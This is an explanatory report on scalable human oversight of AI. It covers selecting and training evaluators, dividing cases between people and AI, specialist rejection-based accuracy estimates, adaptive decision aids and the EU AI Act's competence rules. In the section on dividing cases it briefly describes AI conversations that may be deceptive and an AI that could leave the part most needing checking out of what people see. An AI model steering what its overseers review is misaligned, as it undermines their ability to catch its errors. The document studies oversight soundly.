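Suppose an aid makes no difference on average because it helps half of the evaluators and harms the other half. Individual gains have a standard deviation of σ. The organisation predicts each person's gain and gives the aid only to people whose predicted gain is above zero. If true and predicted gains are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and they are linearly related), average accuracy across all evaluators rises by:

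value of matching = 0.399 × r × σ

Here r is the correlation between predicted and true gains, and 0.399 is the height of the standard bell curve at its centre. The same assumption gives the value of testing candidates and keeping the better half:

value of selection = 0.798 × r × s

In this formula, r is the correlation between test scores and true unaided accuracy, and s is the standard deviation of that accuracy. The multiplier is twice as large because the average now covers only the people who were kept. Under matching, the average also includes the half who go without the aid and so don't change. Some illustrative figures:

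| Policy | Standard deviation | Correlation | Accuracy added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the aid, weak prediction | 3 points (gains) | 0.2 | 0.24 points |
| Matching the aid, strong prediction | 3 points (gains) | 0.8 | 0.96 points |
| Selecting the better half | 6 points (accuracy) | 0.7 | 3.4 points |

Matching helps even less when the aid is good on average. If the aid adds 3 points on average and the spread of gains is the same, few people do worse with it. Withholding it from those people adds only about 0.12 points, even when predictions correlate 0.8 with true gains.

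Predicting gains well also takes a lot of testing. For evaluators who are right about 75% of the time, a 50-question test gives the correlation of 0.7 used in the table. If the organisation instead used 50 questions to measure each person's gain, 25 with the aid and 25 without, the correlation with true gains would be only about 0.24, and matching would add about 0.3 points. Reaching a correlation of 0.8 this way would take about 740 questions with the aid and 740 without. Traits that predicted gains well could replace some of this testing, but calibration, one of the more promising traits, helped to predict radiologists' gains only among radiologists of similar accuracy.

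The selection formula leaves out the cost of finding twice as many candidates as the job needs. An organisation that can't turn anyone away gains nothing from selection, though it can still decide which evaluators get which cases.

### Finding and training good judges

The Good Judgment Project provides good evidence that a track record can identify skilled judges. The project competed in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year, it picked roughly the top 2% of its thousands of volunteers as superforecasters, and they stayed accurate for years.

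Keeping only the top 2% would add about 10 points, compared with 3.4 for keeping the top half, given the same test and spread of ability as in the table. However, the project put its superforecasters in teams together, so some of their continued success may have come from working with good colleagues.

The project's brief training in probability had a lasting benefit, which is evidence that judgment can also be taught. The project assigned people to the course at random, so the improvement was not due to keener people signing up for it.

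In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task, which is closer to oversight, raters' average unaided accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, by which time the pool of raters had more practice. But the researchers did not assign practice at random, so the average could have risen because weaker raters dropped out between rounds, even if nobody learned anything.

### Dividing cases between people and AI

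Bridgers, Jain and colleagues distinguish rater assistance, in which an AI system helps a person judge, from hybridization, in which people and AI judge separately and a rule decides whose verdict counts. Hybridization aims to send each case to whichever of them is more likely to get it right. It needs no interaction between people and aids, because nobody has to use an aid.

Jain and colleagues' rule used the AI rater's confidence, which they measured by having the AI check each sentence 50 times and calculating how often its valid answers agreed. When agreement was 62% or less, they replaced the AI's verdict with the majority vote of the human raters. This affected 280 sentences, about 15% of the total. The human majority was 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI on those sentences, so overall accuracy rose by about 1.6 points (0.15 × 10.8), from 87.7% to 89.3%. They picked the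 62% cutoff because it worked well on this dataset, so the gain on new sentences would probably be a little smaller.

They then tried nine kinds of assistance on the sentences the AI was unsure about, each with a separate group of raters. Only one kind significantly improved accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. It showed raters the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, but not its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the evidence and 61.5% without it, so the evidence did no apparent harm. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict reached 86% when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong.

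Combining the AI's confident verdicts with the majority votes of raters who had this evidence brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. The evidence may not account for all of the extra 2 points, because raters from earlier rounds could take part again, so this group was probably more practised than the unaided raters in the comparison. In the final round, when evidence no longer helped, combining the AI with unaided raters gave 90.3%.

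Dividing cases between people and AI worked less well on a wider range of tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions from eight sources, including hard science exams, long stories and conversations in which an AI might be deceptive. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right 68.9% of the time, and the best rule for dividing cases raised this to 69.3%. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule would have reached 77.8%.

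The AI's confidence was a poor guide to those questions because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong. On the three sets of questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. On one of these sets, people tended to notice attempts at manipulation while the AI noticed technical threats, and the two were about equally accurate overall. A rule that took account of the type of threat might have used both strengths.

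Xu and colleagues also tried having the AI break individual questions into parts and send people the parts it was unsure about. This seemed to help with questions about long stories, but not with detecting deception. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the AI might create subtasks about the advice and none about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. An AI system that decides which parts of its work people see can leave out the part that most needs checking.

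These results come from lay people recruited online, and specialists might have been right more often when the AI was wrong. The study was also far too small to detect a gain of 0.4 points, since its power to do so was about 5%.

Bridgers and colleagues expect people to remain necessary for judging whether an AI system acts in line with human values, since people are the source of those values. A commenter on their post objected that a capable enough AI could predict what a committee of people would decide, so the committee would not need to meet. The researchers replied that someone would still have to check whether the AI's predictions were accurate.

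### Specialists who can only rule things out

Sending a case to the right specialist is hard when nobody knows which field it belongs to. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to use specialists who can say only whether an answer lies within their own field. A cardiologist, for example, might not know what is wrong with a patient but could still rule out heart disease.

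Each possible answer to a question belongs to one specialist. The organisation picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer is theirs. A yes reveals the correct answer, while a no rules out one wrong answer. The organisation can then estimate an AI system's accuracy from how often it chose an answer that a specialist had ruled out:

accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × h

K is the number of possible answers, and h is the share of these questions on which the AI chose the ruled-out answer. The formula works because a right answer never matches the ruled-out one, and a wrong answer matches it one time in K − 1. If there are four possible answers and the AI chose the ruled-out one 5% of the time, it was wrong on about 15% of the questions and right on about 85%.

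A rejection carries less information than a correct answer, so the method needs more rejections to reach the same precision. It needs n × (1 + (K − 2)/accuracy) rejections to match an estimate from n known answers. That is 3.5 times as many with four options (K = 4) and an AI that is right 80% of the time, and 71 times as many with 16 options and an accuracy of 20%.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical abstracts, where they estimated the AI's accuracy at 70.4% from ordinary correct answers and 68.8% from rejections alone. On Japanese financial reports covering 16 industries, the estimates were 21.7% and 26.6%, respectively. The team also used estimates of this kind to guide an automated search for better AI agents, which outperformed hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

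No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the rejections from answers they already knew, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists would make mistakes, and even a few could distort the estimate. Suppose there are four options, the AI is right 80% of the time, and specialists fail to recognise 10% of the cases that belong to them. If those mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the formula would give an accuracy of about 73% for the AI.

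Random questioning is also an inefficient way to check a single AI system. If specialists can recognise cases in their own field, the organisation could send each of the AI's answers to the specialist in the field the AI chose, who could confirm or reject it directly. But random questioning lets the organisation collect the judgments before it has any AI answers, then reuse them to test several systems.

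### Aids that adapt to the evaluator

Choosing an aid to suit each person has had less success. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had people decide which of two sets of exercises suited a fictional person. On each question, participants got no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation. The researchers recorded 142 people using these aids in random combinations. They then used reinforcement learning, which finds the actions that earn the most reward, to choose an aid based on the participant's knowledge, their need for cognition and whether the AI was right.

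In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, participants whose aids followed this policy were more accurate than those who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. This was true of people with a high or low need for cognition. In the second experiment, people with a low need for cognition were right 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

Most of the benefit seems to have come from hiding the AI's advice when it was wrong. The policy could do this because the researchers gave it information about which recommendations were wrong, a simplification they acknowledge is unrealistic. With only two options, a system with this information could have given the right answer every time. A real system would have to rely on the AI's confidence, which was a poor guide to whether its advice was right in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

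The study also offers little evidence for matching by need for cognition. The best policies for accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.10), and nobody received the policy meant for the other group. However, when people had to click a button to get help, those low in need for cognition clicked 21% of the time and the others 52%, so the button gave the first group little more help than no aid.

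Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, directly compared matched and mismatched assistance, which most studies don't do. Participants had 20 minutes to solve logic puzzles about treating sick aliens. The researchers gave deliberately wrong advice on two early puzzles and classed people who tended to accept it as overreliers. They then gave some people the advice policy designed for their group and others the policy designed for the opposite group. The overreliers' policy showed no advice when the AI was uncertain. The policy for everyone else always showed advice, though on some easy puzzles people had to answer before seeing it.

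The experiment had 526 participants. Matched aids did not significantly improve accuracy across all of them (p = 0.11), although they helped overreliers. The table rearranges the results by the policy people actually received, with accuracy in points above or below the AI's own:

| Policy | Overreliers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for overreliers | +3 | +8 |
| Designed for everyone else | −3 | +5 |
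| Advice always shown first | −3 | +9 |
| Aids chosen at random | −10 | +9 |

The overreliers' policy did better than the other tailored policy in both groups, by 6 points among overreliers and 3 among everyone else. The difference between 6 and 3 is only about one standard error, so comparing these two policies shows no clear interaction between policy and group, and no sign of a crossover. Giving everyone the overreliers' policy would have put average accuracy about 6 points above the AI's, compared with 4 for the matched policies, and the organisation could have skipped the test. But this policy had an unrealistic advantage, because the AI counted as uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong.

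The two planted errors may still be useful for finding people who need help, since they identified overreliers with 92% accuracy in a first experiment. Questionnaires did much worse. Overreliers had significantly lower need for cognition in that experiment but not in the second. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) likewise reports that overreliance was stable throughout a session but only marginally related to personality.

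An aid can also change the habit it was meant to suit. Among people who were not overreliers, those who received the policy designed for them later accepted 41% of wrong advice, compared with 18% for those given randomly chosen aids. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that seeing a mixture of aids teaches people to verify the AI's answers.

Matching works better when people need different help. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that learns from each person's decisions which support to offer and when. The tool beat fixed policies on an image task designed so that people had different strengths. On general knowledge questions, most people did better with a language model's help, and personalised support typically only equalled the best fixed policy. Project MATCH had a similar difficulty, since several of the traits it studied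 predicted how well patients would do but not which therapy to give them.

Conditions also matter when choosing an aid by expertise, even though the evidence from teaching makes expertise seem a safer basis for the choice. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough* (2025) describes an AI assistant that adapted its answers to people's expertise during a timed certification exam. It moderately improved their results. Non-experts prefer detailed examples and explanations when they aren't rushed, but these were less useful to them under time pressure.

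### The costs of testing and selecting people

Selection, matching and planted errors all require questions with known answers. Those questions may be easier than the ones an organisation most needs people to judge, or differ in other ways, so skill on them may not transfer. If skill on the test questions correlates 0.5 with skill on the real ones, the 3.4-point gain from selecting the better half of evaluators shrinks to about 1.7 points. An organisation can reduce this risk by testing people on recent cases from the job, once it knows the right answers.

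Planting errors in real work also means that someone has to make sure nobody acts on them. Evaluators who learn to spot the planted errors may be careful only with those.

Selection can also produce a team whose members all think alike. For example, the three highest scorers from one profession may have learned to overlook the same things. If three evaluators are each right 80% of the time but always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right only 80% of the time. Three evaluators who are each right 75% of the time but make independent errors would reach 84% by majority vote. An organisation that uses panels should therefore test the accuracy of whole panels as well as individuals.

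### The EU's competence rule

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The Act also requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on them too much, and override or stop them.

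This rule calls for selection and training, but it does not set a test of competence or require anyone to match aids to individuals. For a hospital, radiologists' accuracy on cases that include AI errors would be stronger evidence of competence than their qualifications, since the radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' experiment misdiagnosed half of the patients for whom they had wrong advice. Overseers also need authority, because one who spots an error but can't overturn the decision will not prevent the harm.

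In an article from Harvard's engineering school, Buçinca argues that rules like these assume that adding a person will reduce an algorithm's errors. Her experiments suggest this depends on how the person and the AI work together. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the Act usually requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check offers more protection if the two people tend to make different mistakes.

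The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.
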